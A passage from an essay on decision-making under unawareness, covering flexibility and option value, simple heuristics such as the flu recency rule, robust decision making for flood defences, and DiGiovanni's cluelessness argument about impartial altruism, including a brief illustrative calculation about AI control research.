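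This approach cleverly avoids a list of events, but it uses a list of feelings instead. The diner does not foresee the heatwave, but she acts as if she foresaw every way she might come to rank the dishes. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that if she really does foresee all these rankings, it is unclear whether anything relevant remains unforeseen. They take no position on this, and allow that the list may only be a useful way to describe the choices of someone who cannot imagine what might happen.

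A more serious problem for the planner is that the theory describes a desire for flexibility without giving her a reason to have one. She values the permanent plant and the removable plant equally, which is consistent with Kreps's conditions because her list contains only one future ranking, on which she keeps the plant. A colleague with a longer list would pay for removability and be just as consistent. As with Karni and Vierø's utility of the unknown, the theory does not show which of them is right.

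Someone who values flexibility may also misjudge how she will use it. In *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, Ahn and Sarver combine a theory of how people choose menus with a theory of what they later choose from them. They identify the conditions under which the tastes a person seems to expect match the tastes she turns out to have. If those conditions don't hold, she might make sacrifices to keep options she will never use and give up others she will badly want.

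### Steerable and observable choices

Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015), in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math*, give practical advice for problems too uncertain to model. They borrow the idea of robustness from Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, which ranks options by how wrong estimates could be before the result became unacceptable. When nobody can calculate robustness, they recommend using adaptability as a proxy.

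Under their guidelines, people should prepare for more surprises than they intuitively expect and keep enough options open to avoid settling a question too early. They should also favour courses of action that they can steer after starting and whose consequences they can observe. These courses should not use up scarce resources, require large sunk costs (money that can't be recovered), or be expensive to switch away from.

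This advice fits the planner's inequality well. She is more likely to notice a hazard in time if she can observe the plant's effects, which raises *r*. She gains more from a warning if switching is easy. If she can control how the plant runs, she may be able to reduce the danger by running it at half capacity instead of removing it. She can make all of these judgements without knowing what the hazard is. The guidelines are more useful than a simple instruction to prefer reversible choices, because a choice that is reversible in principle helps little if nobody can tell when to reverse it.

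Smithson and Ben-Haim illustrate the guidelines with the medical response to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Vietnam. In late February, a hospital in Hanoi admitted a man with a severe pneumonia that doctors could not identify, and staff soon fell ill. Doctors isolated patients and tightened infection control weeks before laboratories identified the virus. At the end of April, the World Health Organization declared Vietnam the first country to have contained the disease.

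Isolation is a good example of a steerable measure, because doctors can extend it to more people or lift it. Its effects were also observable, since people who caught SARS usually fell ill within about ten days, so a drop in new cases soon showed that the measures were working. Doctors were fortunate that patients were rarely infectious before they had symptoms. If the virus had often spread before symptoms appeared, they would have isolated people too late and taken too long to learn whether isolation was working. Their response was sensible either way, but how quickly it succeeded depended on a fact about the virus that nobody knew when they chose it.

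### When keeping options open goes wrong

Waiting can itself have irreversible effects. The planner who waits loses the first period's yield for good. The conservationist who keeps the moth in its cage can release it next year, but may not be able to bring back the plants that the cactus has smothered by then. Time spent on a pause, such as one in AI development, is also lost.

Climate policy has the same problem on a large scale. Gollier and colleagues quote a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. It warned that countries that cut emissions quickly might scrap power stations and factories they later learned they could have kept, while countries that delayed might have to cut faster later and scrap more. The economist Charles Kolstad added that a country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low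 cannot get its money back at once. In his model, this irreversibility can make it better to control less pollution until more is known.

Decision-makers therefore have to compare what each option would close off before they can apply the rule "prefer what can be undone." The comparison is easy if one option would destroy a species and the other would waste a year's budget. It is much harder when a government must choose between a permanent change to the climate and a permanent loss of income for poor countries, and knowing that both are irreversible does not help it choose.

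The option to reverse a choice can also lose value over time. In the plant example, if removal costs *R* instead of 1, the removable plant is worth 5.1 − 0.3*R*. This is better than waiting as long as *R* is below 10, so the planner could greatly underestimate the cost and still choose correctly. But the cost may rise quickly once the plant is running. If a town grows up around it and workers buy houses there, removing the plant would hurt people who were not there when she made her estimate, and who could vote against it. She should therefore estimate the cost of removal at the time she might need it, which may be many times the cost on the day the plant opens.

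Having more options isn't always an advantage. Kreps assumed that adding options to a menu never makes it worse, but Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption to allow for people who want to avoid temptation or who gain by committing themselves when dealing with others. For example, a regulator may keep the power to withdraw a permit at any time so that she can respond to bad news. The developer may then refuse to invest in cleaner equipment because he might never recover the cost, which makes bad news more likely.

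People can also exploit flexibility. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interest groups may take advantage of a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism. A government might call an import ban temporary, then renew it every year because the evidence is still incomplete. The ban would be formally reversible, but the people with the power to lift it would benefit from keeping it.

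A deeper objection is that people judge whether a choice is reversible with the same limited awareness that made them want reversibility. The planner's belief that she can remove the plant before any damage occurs depends on the kinds of damage she has in mind. The decision to use asbestos, for example, might have seemed easy to reverse, because a builder can stop using it in a day. But as Gollier and colleagues note, the risk of asbestosis seems to depend on how long people have been exposed, and stopping does not remove past exposure.

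She can have some doubt that removal would work and still prefer the removable plant. If removal fails to prevent the loss in a fraction *f* of the cases in which she attempts it, the plant is worth 4.8 − 6*f*, which is better than waiting if *f* is below 45%. For an unlisted hazard, she cannot estimate *f* by examining how the damage would occur, so she has to rely on general features, such as whether the plant releases anything that persists, accumulates or reproduces. If it does, she has good reason to doubt that removing the plant would undo its effects, even if she cannot say what those effects are.

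### Options for the far future

Longtermists, who think that our actions' effects on the far future are especially important morally, extend the case for keeping options open to humanity as a whole. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that one of the aims most robust to uncertainty about long-run effects is preventing outcomes that would permanently close off humanity's choices, such as extinction or an unending dictatorship. Later generations, who would know more than we do, could then decide what to do with the future.

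The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that keeping options open does not escape the problem of unawareness. For the strategy to work, having more options must lead to better futures on the whole, even after counting consequences that nobody has thought of. He calls this outcome robustness. The particular policy must also keep options open once its own unknown side effects are included, which he calls implementation robustness. A campaign to prevent extinction could fail either condition. It might increase the risk through some effect its organisers never considered, or it might succeed and leave the future to people who do great harm with it.

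Quasi-option value theory offers little help here because it assumes that the person who keeps the option is also the one who uses it. A planner will ignore her own option unless using it serves her aims, so its value to her can't be negative, but an option that someone else will use can have a negative value. If there is a 0.4 probability that later generations would use their freedom to do something worth 100 by our standards, and a 0.6 probability that they would do something worth −100, then preserving that freedom is worth −20. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of the actual probability, and the values at stake may depend on possibilities nobody has considered.

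A longtermist might answer that she would give later generations knowledge and good institutions as well as options. That would help if wiser people reliably make better choices, which is plausible over decades. But if she can't tell whether the existence of later generations will make the world better overall, she can't assume that making them more capable will do so. She needs evidence about how people will use power in circumstances unlike any she knows, and the success of flexible plans over a few years provides very little.

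This objection is much weaker against the removable plant. Within a few years, the planner, or a successor with similar duties, will decide whether to take it down, and people living along the river will be able to tell her if something has gone wrong.

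## Heuristics as rational procedures

The planner who pays extra for a removable plant may never find out whether it was the best option. Some philosophers and psychologists would ask her to defend only her way of deciding, not the results of every choice she makes with it.

### What to do and how to decide

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, apply this idea to choices whose long-run effects nobody can know. They begin with the longtermist claim that effects on the far future usually make up most of an option's expected value. Even the time someone gets up may affect whom she meets and what she writes, and so how people live centuries from now. But she has no idea whether getting up early makes the far future better or worse. If she does not know most of the value of her options, it is unclear how she could rationally choose between them. They call this the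 problem of decision paralysis. They also describe a problem of demandingness, because modelling all the relevant contingencies would take her years.

They reject several solutions. Gathering evidence takes even more effort, and it is itself an action with unknown long-run effects. If she assigned precise probabilities, her choice could depend on whether the chance of preventing some catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁴, which nobody can judge. The unknown effects would cancel out only by a striking coincidence, because she usually has some evidence on both sides and no reason to think that it balances exactly. Using ranges of probabilities doesn't help either, because a permissive rule for ranges allows almost anything, including spending a day poisoning pigeons, and a strict one forbids every option.

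Thorstad and Mogensen's own solution uses a distinction that the economist Herbert Simon drew in 1976. Substantive rationality concerns what to do, such as whether to release the moth. Procedural rationality concerns how to decide what to do, such as whether to build a model, ask an expert or follow a rule of thumb. A person can succeed at one and fail at the other. Frank, an investor in one of their examples, makes a rational choice in an irrational way when he buys the shares that his evidence favours only because voices in his head tell him to. It can also be rational to adopt an irrational way of deciding. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man would do well to drive himself temporarily mad, if he could, because threats don't work on someone who can't respond to them. Thorstad and Mogensen conclude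 that a person may know how she ought to decide even when she doesn't know how to tell which option is best.

They illustrate this with three decisions. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of long-run effects. Someone with $500 should pass the decision to a better-equipped organisation if possible, and otherwise do a quick version of the same analysis. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and consider only the short-term consequences. Seven features of a decision explain the differences.

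| Feature | When it favours a simpler procedure |
|---|---|
| Decision costs | Deliberation takes a lot of time, money or energy |
| Predictability | More analysis would barely improve forecasts of the long-run effects |
| Stakes | Little depends on finding the best option |
| Number of variables | A forecast would need many inputs |
| Auxiliary assumptions | The modeller has to add assumptions that the data do not settle |
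| Estimation bias | The inputs are themselves estimates and may be systematically wrong |
| Testability | Nobody can compare the model's forecasts with results |

Decision costs, predictability and stakes matter because thinking takes time and money. Suppose one of two options is worth $100 more than the other. A rule of thumb picks the better one 70% of the time and costs $1 to use, while a detailed model picks it 75% of the time and costs $10. The model improves the expected result by $5 but costs $9 more, so the rule is the better procedure. If the difference between the options were $1,000, the model would improve the expected result by $50, well above its extra cost. The other four features would matter even if thinking were free, because a complicated model can give worse answers than a simple one.

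This is a good answer to the problem of demandingness, since people have a reason not to deliberate for long when little depends on the result. It is a weaker answer to paralysis. To compare the two procedures in the example, a person has to know how often each picks the better option, and she can't know this if most of an option's value lies in the far future. Frank's case does not remove this difficulty. One lucky purchase does not justify trusting the voices, but the obvious objection to them, that they are an unreliable guide to shares, is still about results.

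Thorstad and Mogensen rely on the judgement that it is fairly clear how people should decide in their three cases. In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni replies that such judgements seem extremely unreliable when the aim is to improve the far future. He is right if a good procedure must tend to produce better results over the very long run, but his point is weaker if we only want to know whether someone was careless.

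The seven features also conflict in the decisions for which people usually propose precaution. A policymaker considering geoengineering faces very high stakes, which favours a detailed analysis, but nobody can test her model at full scale, which favours a simple one. Thorstad and Mogensen do not say how to weigh the features against each other, though they suspect that decision-makers with large resources can do better with detailed models. They also do not defend precaution or reversibility in particular. For everyday choices, they recommend ignoring long-run effects, which is closer to the naive rule than to keeping the moth in its cage.

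### Gigerenzer's evidence for simple rules

Much of the evidence for simple procedures comes from Gigerenzer's research programme. He and his colleagues think that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each of which works well in some environments and badly in others. A complete heuristic has rules for where to look for information, when to stop looking and how to choose. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can stop looking and predict that the player she recognises will win. The researchers test such heuristics against more complex methods, using data that were not used to build either.

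*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this kind. The complex method was Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States related to flu. Its developers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. In 2009 it missed the swine flu outbreak, which did not follow the usual winter pattern. Google's engineers expanded the model to about 160 variables, but the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the system down in 2015.

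The simple rule, which the team call the recency heuristic, predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the latest weekly figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It uses one number and has no parameters to estimate. The team compared it with Google Flu Trends over every week for which Google's predictions exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. On average, the heuristic missed the true share by 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

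Those figures come from the CDC's final reports, which the agency completes after the week has ended. The team repeated the test with the initial reports where these were available, which is closer to what a forecaster would have had at the time. The average error was then 0.27 for the heuristic and 0.42 for Google. A linear regression on the same number, with two parameters that the team updated each week, had an error of 0.24. The study is therefore good evidence that a very simple rule can beat a complex system on new data, but not that the simplest rule is always best.

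In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, the econometrician Jennifer Castle (2021) thinks the recency heuristic did well because it was adaptable, not because it was simple. She considers what happens when an average shifts without warning. Suppose flu accounts for 2% of doctor visits for years and then jumps to 5%. A model built around the old average will keep predicting about 2% and will be wrong by 3 points every week until someone updates it. The recency heuristic is wrong by 3 points once and then predicts 5%. A rule that always predicted 2% would be even simpler but would do as badly as the outdated model.

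Castle adds that a highly complex method won a recent forecasting competition, and that the recency heuristic cannot keep up with an exponentially growing epidemic. In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, the heuristic's developers propose another simple rule, which is to predict that the latest trend, rather than the latest value, will continue.

Castle's explanation matters for unawareness because a forecaster who has never thought of swine flu can still use the recency heuristic, and her forecasts will recover from an outbreak. They recover because a new figure arrives every week and one bad forecast does little damage. This supports Scott's advice to take small steps and observe the results. It supports precaution much less, because the heuristic doesn't prevent the first mistake.

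### Bias, variance and missing factors

Statisticians have a general explanation for why ignoring information can improve a prediction. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, illustrates it by trying to work out where a man lived from the locations of 15 burglaries he committed in Baltimore County, Maryland. One method takes the average location of the burglaries. A more sophisticated one gives every place on the map a probability of being his home, assuming that burglars are less likely to offend farther from home. With all 15 locations, the sophisticated method was almost exactly right and the average was about 1.5 kilometres off. But when Brighton repeatedly drew random samples of fewer than nine burglaries, the average was more accurate.

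Imagine giving a method many different samples and recording its prediction each time. Its bias is the distance between the average of those predictions and the truth. Its variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Noise is randomness that no method can remove. For squared errors,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Averaging the crime locations gives a biased estimate of where this burglar lived, because his home was not at the centre of his crimes, but the estimate changes little from sample to sample. The sophisticated method has low bias with plenty of data, but its predictions vary widely when there is little.

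Thorstad and Mogensen use this result to argue that people may decide no better, and perhaps worse, if they try to take long-run effects into account. Forecasting those effects requires many variables and many assumptions that nobody can check, both of which tend to increase the variance. DiGiovanni objects that the argument is "irrelevant" when the problem is misspecification, meaning that the model leaves out or misdescribes something important.

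An invented example shows how much this objection matters. Leaving noise aside, suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, while a flexible model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 25. Suppose also that both omit a factor that shifts their biases by the same amount.

| | Simple rule | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| No missing factor | 3² + 4 = 13 | 1² + 25 = 26 |
| Missing factor adds 5 to both biases | 8² + 4 = 68 | 6² + 25 = 61 |
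| Missing factor subtracts 5 from both biases | (−2)² + 4 = 8 | (−4)² + 25 = 41 |

The simple rule has half the error of the flexible model at first, but it does worse once the missing factor adds more than 3.25 to both biases. Neither variance changes, so someone who looked only at variance would not notice the reversal.

DiGiovanni is therefore right that low variance does not protect a rule against missing factors. But calling variance "irrelevant" is too strong, because it still contributes to the total error. The formula also already includes misspecification, which Brighton identifies with the bias term. The real difficulty is measuring bias, because a forecaster has to know the truth to do so, whereas she can estimate variance by trying a method on different samples.

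Brighton accepts this and claims only that some methods are more rational than others for a given task. Researchers can compare rival methods on new data and prefer the one with smaller errors, even if they do not know the best possible method. This is a good reply for flu forecasts and burglaries, where a missing factor eventually shows up in the errors. It does not help with the effects of getting up early on the distant future, which nobody has observed, as Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge. A ranking based on good data can also become unreliable if the world changes. For example, Brighton notes that banks may start to fail for new reasons after governments introduce new regulations.

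A defender of the simple rule might say that she has no idea whether the missing factor adds 5 or subtracts 5. If both are equally likely, the average errors are 38 for the simple rule and 51 for the flexible model, so the simple rule keeps its lead of 13. But she is then assuming that the unknowns balance, and Thorstad and Mogensen reject a very similar assumption about the long-run effects of actions.

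A decision-maker who uses a simple rule can at least argue that suspecting it leaves something out is not in itself a reason to prefer a more complicated model, which may leave out the same thing and also have higher variance. If results arrive often enough, she can check which method does better. Otherwise, she can say that she avoided false precision, but not that her rule is likely to be more accurate.

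Even this claim does not favour precaution over the naive rule. Suppose the conservationist wants to correct her figure of 89 for the moth by adding an estimate of its unlisted effects. If the estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 30, it adds 900 to her expected squared error. Leaving the effects out adds the square of their true value. She will be more accurate if she ignores them unless they are worth more than 30 in either direction, and she doesn't know whether they are.

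### Methods for deep uncertainty

Governments and companies can use more elaborate procedures than a person making an everyday decision. Many of their rules of thumb are specific. The technology company Cisco, for instance, had a rule that any company it bought should have no more than 75 employees, at least 75% of them engineers. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad argues that institutions also have heuristics that apply to many different problems, namely the methods that analysts have developed for deep uncertainty. This is uncertainty about basic parts of the decision, such as the probabilities, the outcomes or how much the outcomes matter.

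Although some of these methods require large computer simulations, Thorstad calls them heuristics because they leave out a good deal of relevant information and guide the whole process of deciding, including the search for options. He thinks they suit institutions because institutions have skilled staff, deliberate in groups and often make high-stakes decisions.

One of the best known is robust decision making, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed. It works roughly as follows.

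1. Analysts build a model of the system, such as a river and its flood defences, and list some policies to compare.
2. They use a computer to generate a wide range of plausible futures.
3. They work out how each policy would perform in each future. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that future.
4. They use the results to design new policies and to revise the set of futures, then repeat the comparison until the improvements become small or the analysis becomes too expensive.

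Suppose a city is choosing a flood wall. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of building and flooding under three possible rises in sea level.

| Policy | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2 | 22 | 42 | 32 |
| High wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised if the river passes a set level | 3 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

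The analysts first see that the low wall is disastrous if the sea rises a lot and that the high wall is wasteful if it does not, so they consider a low wall that the city can raise later. This policy is never the cheapest but always close to it, and they can see this without deciding how likely each rise is. It is an adaptive plan with a trigger, because the city commits now to measuring the river and to raising the wall when the water reaches a certain level.

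Thorstad describes a real case of this problem, the Thames Estuary 2100 project, in which London's planners had to plan flood defences to last a century. If they built too low, historic parts of central London could flood, and if they built too high, they would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so the planners supplemented traditional decision analysis with ideas from the newer methods. The project shows that planners can use these ideas for a major public decision, but most of the century is still to come, so it is too early to judge how well the ideas work.

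Thorstad answers the objection that the planners should simply maximise expected utility by arguing that a standard for judging actions need not be a good procedure for choosing them. Parents who act directly out of love, for example, may do more good than parents who calculate the expected utility of each kindness. Similarly, an institution could accept expected utility as the standard and still do better with robust decision making, because a probabilistic model of similar quality would cost too much. He adds that reputable consultants often refuse to build such models under very deep uncertainty because they cannot make them reliable.

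This answers the critic's objection in principle, but Thorstad also needs evidence that the newer methods lead to good decisions. He argues partly that institutions developed them for this kind of problem, as the oil company Shell did when it used scenarios to plan long-term investments. Their use of a method is some evidence that it works if results come back within a few years and managers can drop a method that fails, but it is weak evidence for decisions whose results take a century to appear, because a method could become popular simply by helping a committee agree.

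These methods can reduce some kinds of unawareness. The analysts in the example discovered a policy they had not considered. By running many simulations, they may also find a dangerous combination of familiar conditions, such as a high tide during heavy rain, that nobody had pictured. If they consult engineers and people who live by the river, they can learn of possibilities those people already know about.

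Analysts will still miss anything that is not in the model and that nobody they consult has thought of. In the flood example, they assume in every simulation that water comes over the wall. If it could also rise through the ground behind the wall, simulating another ten thousand sea levels would not reveal this. After so much work, they might even become more confident in their list, and so less likely to suspect a gap.

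Triggers can protect the city against some of these remaining surprises. If the planners agree to raise the wall when the river reaches a certain level, the plan can work even if the river rises for a reason nobody has thought of. But it will not help with groundwater, which they are not measuring, or with a flood that arrives before the builders finish.

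## The sceptical view that unawareness undermines the heuristics too

The planners of a flood wall want to protect one city for about a century, and they can measure the river as they go. Someone who wants the best outcome for everyone, everywhere and at all times, has far more to foresee and will never see most of the results. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness leaves such a person with no reason to prefer one option to another, whether she calculates expected values or follows a rule such as precaution.

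### The argument

DiGiovanni writes mainly for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of them are impartial, meaning they give everyone's welfare equal weight, however distant the person. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out his argument in three premises.

1. A person is justified in preferring option A to option B on impartial grounds only if she has reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
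2. If she understands the consequences too coarsely, she has no reason to expect this idealised self to favour A, to favour B or to rank them equally.
3. Because of unawareness, people's understanding of any two options is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any option to any other on impartial grounds.

The threat to heuristics comes from Premise 1. Grant and Quiggin also judge a rule by what a better-informed observer would think of it, but they count the rule's past success as evidence that the observer would approve. DiGiovanni asks why the rule would pick the options that the idealised self favours. Thorstad and Mogensen's defence of sensible procedures doesn't answer this question, because it gives no reason to think that following those procedures will make the world as a whole better.

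Premise 3 rests on two kinds of ignorance. The largest consequences may be ones nobody has thought of, and people have only vague descriptions of the futures they have thought of. For example, "an AI system with the wrong aims takes over" covers both a future with no people and one in which people keep 1% of the reachable universe.

Some critics reply that people lack complete models in everyday life too, and still choose well. DiGiovanni answers that a person's understanding becomes too coarse when her comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it is unclear when this happens, and that understanding is not too coarse in at least some contrived choices. DiGiovanni has hedged his conclusion, telling one commenter that people are "probably" clueless about every comparison at present, and that much more evidence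 and better concepts might change this for some comparisons.

### Ranges that leave two options unranked

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces an option's single expected value with a set of expected values. The decision-maker lists the futures she can think of, adds a catch-all for the rest, and imagines several more specific versions of each. She gives every version a value, but she can't say how likely the versions are, so she uses many sets of probabilities and calculates each option's expected value under each set. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every set of probabilities. If neither option is better, and their expected values are not equal under every set, she cannot rank them.

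Suppose a policymaker must either deploy a new technology now or wait. Deploying brings a known benefit of 5. Her choice will also affect whether later generations govern themselves well, which is worth 100, or badly, which is worth 0. She can defend two sets of probabilities. Under the first, good government is 60% likely if she deploys and 50% likely if she waits. Under the second, the figures are 45% and 55%.

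| | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 5 + 60 = 65 | 50 |
| Second set | 5 + 45 = 50 | 55 |

Deploying is better under the first set and worse under the second, so the options are unranked. They are not equal, because a small improvement to one of two equal options would make it better. Here, if the known benefit rose from 5 to 6, waiting would still be better under the second set. Options with overlapping ranges can still be ranked. If waiting were worth 58 under the first set and 40 under the second, its range would overlap with that of deploying, but deploying would be better under both.

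DiGiovanni's own example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems in check even if they have bad aims. In one calculation, the research makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely and a future run by benevolent humans one point more likely. On a scale where the AI takeover is worth 0.7, the research's net effect is +0.0058 if the benevolent future is worth 2 and −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2. He made up these numbers and says that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. But the calculation shows only that the net effect can switch between positive and negative within ranges as wide as his. He quotes a passage in which Greaves and MacAskill say they think no reasonable set of probabilities makes work on AI risk anywhere near that weak. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

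The ranking rule gives no special protection to secure options. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 under both sets, a modest project is worth 1 under both, and a gamble is worth 10 under one and −10 under the other. The rule ranks the modest project above doing nothing but doesn't rank the gamble against either, so it gives the policymaker no reason to prefer the modest project to the gamble. DiGiovanni infers that someone who waits, spending years looking for a project that is sure to do some good, may have no impartial reason to prefer it to whatever she would have done otherwise. Stewart's second stage, choosing the option with the highest minimum, would favour the modest project. DiGiovanni stops before that stage because he regards any method of reducing the set to a single figure as arbitrary.

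Several people attacked this strictness in a 2026 essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum. The competition received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, withheld a prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an exceptional entry.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single dissenting set of probabilities can turn a clear preference into no preference. He prefers degrees of justification. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the policymaker this is (57.5 − 52.5) / (7.5 + 2.5) = 0.5 in favour of deploying. Vinding suggests that research and flexible resources would score well, which would give reversibility some support. Aldred and Tremlett report that one judge replied that the edges of the ranges are too fuzzy to give even a degree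 of justification. If the bottom of the range for deploying were 40 instead of 50, the score would fall from 0.5 to zero.

Elliott Thornley, who won first place, argued that some options can be ruled out even on DiGiovanni's terms. Suppose the policymaker could also run a pilot, worth 55 under the first set and 51 under the second. Tossing a coin between deploying and waiting would have an expected value of 57.5 under the first set and 52.5 under the second, which is better than the pilot under both. If this is right, some impartial preferences are justified after all. But the argument counts against precaution, because the kind of option it rules out is a compromise that does tolerably under every set and best under none. One of the judges also doubted that anyone could identify such options in practice.

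### Discoveries that reversed the verdict

To support premise 3, DiGiovanni points to considerations that made an apparently good action look bad, or the reverse. For instance, a campaign against eating beef seems to help animals, but it may increase suffering because people who give up beef replace some of it with meat from smaller animals, which spend more days on factory farms per calorie. He also cites discoveries of whole new groups that an action might affect. He expects more reversals because they have kept happening.

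DiGiovanni's argument is close to Grant and Quiggin's induction from past surprises but leads to a different conclusion. They assume that surprises mostly count against the risky option, and so recommend caution. DiGiovanni thinks the next discovery could count against any option, including the cautious one. He adds that people do not come across considerations at random. Someone who likes to act may notice reasons for acting, and someone who fears blame may notice reasons against it. People therefore can't assume that the considerations they have missed resemble the ones they have found.

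Robi Rahman, a commenter on the Forum, replied that if discoveries reveal which way estimates are biased, people should correct for the bias and act. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and that nobody knows how to weigh them against one another.

DiGiovanni relies on examples of later discoveries overturning an assessment, and much of his argument's strength depends on how common such reversals are. If one assessment in ten had been overturned, a person might reasonably bet on her current assessment. DiGiovanni could reply that nobody has confirmed the other nine, since nobody has seen all of their consequences. He proposes testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often such discoveries have occurred, to see which methods remain reliable. These tests would provide valuable evidence, but only about fields in which somebody eventually learns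 the answer.

### Whether local success carries over

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that obeying common-sense moral rules such as "the ends don't justify the means" often seems to bring unexpected good outcomes, while breaking them often seems to bring unexpected bad ones. DiGiovanni quotes this passage in *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*

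DiGiovanni asks why success of this kind should carry over from local problems to the far future. He trusts people's judgement where they understand what produces the results and have succeeded consistently in similar cases, and he thinks neither condition holds when they consider all consequences everywhere. Keeping a promise usually turns out well within a few years because people remember who kept their word, but that mechanism may have no effect on how people live ten thousand years from now.

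A rule's local record may matter little in itself if the far-future effects are much larger. Suppose a rule picks the option with better local results 80% of the time. If a right choice gains 1 and a wrong choice loses 1, the rule gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Suppose also that the far-future effects add a gain or loss of 1,000, and that the rule picks the option with the better far future with probability *p*. Its average gain from those effects is 1,000 × (2*p* − 1). This is 20 if *p* is 51%, but if *p* is below 49.97%, the rule does harm overall. The 80% local success rate therefore matters mainly as evidence about *p*.

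Some critics think it is enough evidence. In DiGiovanni's summary, Lewis argues that people's judgements about what does the most good are at least slightly better than chance, as they are in geopolitical forecasting. DiGiovanni replies that such judgements may systematically follow something other than the truth, and that it is unclear how to weigh this against the forecasting evidence.

He is right that local success does not by itself show that *p* is above one half. Karnofsky's defender needs a mechanism that lasts. One candidate is that honest dealing may help to build institutions that later generations inherit. But stable institutions can also preserve a cruel practice for centuries, so the defender has to argue for the mechanism, not just name it. Precaution is harder to defend than honesty here, because a long delay may change which technologies, institutions and people come to exist,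 and a good record with mines and pesticides is very little evidence about whether those changes are for the better.

### What the argument leaves alone

DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial concern with all consequences and to any other values with equally wide scope. He says that rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he adds that refraining from something intuitively evil requires much less justification than trying to do good, though he does not claim to have a complete theory.

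The sceptical view also allows precautions to be justified by limited aims. The conservationist cares only about weeds and pests, and the regulator of the mine may answer only for the region's groundwater. Both can defend a precaution by its likely effect on what they are responsible for, and can test that defence against experience. A government could also treat precaution as a duty not to expose its citizens to dangers that nobody has studied. But none of them can conclude from this that the precaution is best for everyone who will ever live.

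It may be hard to keep limited aims separate from unlimited ones. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026), the invitation to the competition, drew a question about what would count as a constructive answer, and Tremlett passed on a judge's view that any plausible morality tells us to save two drowning children rather than one, all else being equal. Such a morality therefore gives some weight to consequences and has to explain how it does so without bringing cluelessness back.

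### Setting aside what one cannot judge

One explanation is that people should act on the consequences they can judge and set aside the rest, which philosophers call bracketing. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends a version of this method. A donor first sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. If she is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, the method favours the bed nets.

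The method can reject an option whose total effects would be better whatever happens. Suppose the chance of a wet decade could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and a new canal would have these effects.

| | Farmer | Miller | Fisherman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet decade | −1 | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Dry decade | −1 | −5 | 10 | 4 |

The miller's and the fisherman's expected gains each run from −2 to 7 across that range, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside. The farmer is certain to lose, so the method rejects the canal, although building it is better by 4 in total in either case. Philosophers who first examined the method rejected it for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* replies that moral reasons come from individual people, and that nobody should override the one person with a clear complaint for the sake of a total. One of the judges moved towards bottom-up bracketing after reading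 the essay, but remained pessimistic about whether it would guide action. Saving a child from malaria affects who is born later, so a donation may be clearly good for some future people and clearly bad for others. In that case the method does not set those people aside, and the donor is as clueless about the total effect on them as before.

DiGiovanni objects more generally that a person can group effects in many ways and get different answers. This is less of a problem for a person or institution that already has a limited responsibility, such as a health ministry, because that responsibility determines how to group the effects.

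Bracketing allows people to act, but it gives little support to precaution. If the conservationist is clueless about the unlisted effects of releasing the moth, she sets them aside and is left with her original table, which favours release by 89. The planner who pays extra for a removable plant has the same difficulty, because the extra money buys protection against a hazard she can't describe. They can justify these precautions only if they have enough evidence about the unlisted effects to stop setting them aside.

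### Ignoring the problem

A simpler response is to keep choosing the option that looks best. If DiGiovanni is wrong, that option really is better, and if he is right, no option is better than another, so we lose nothing by choosing it.

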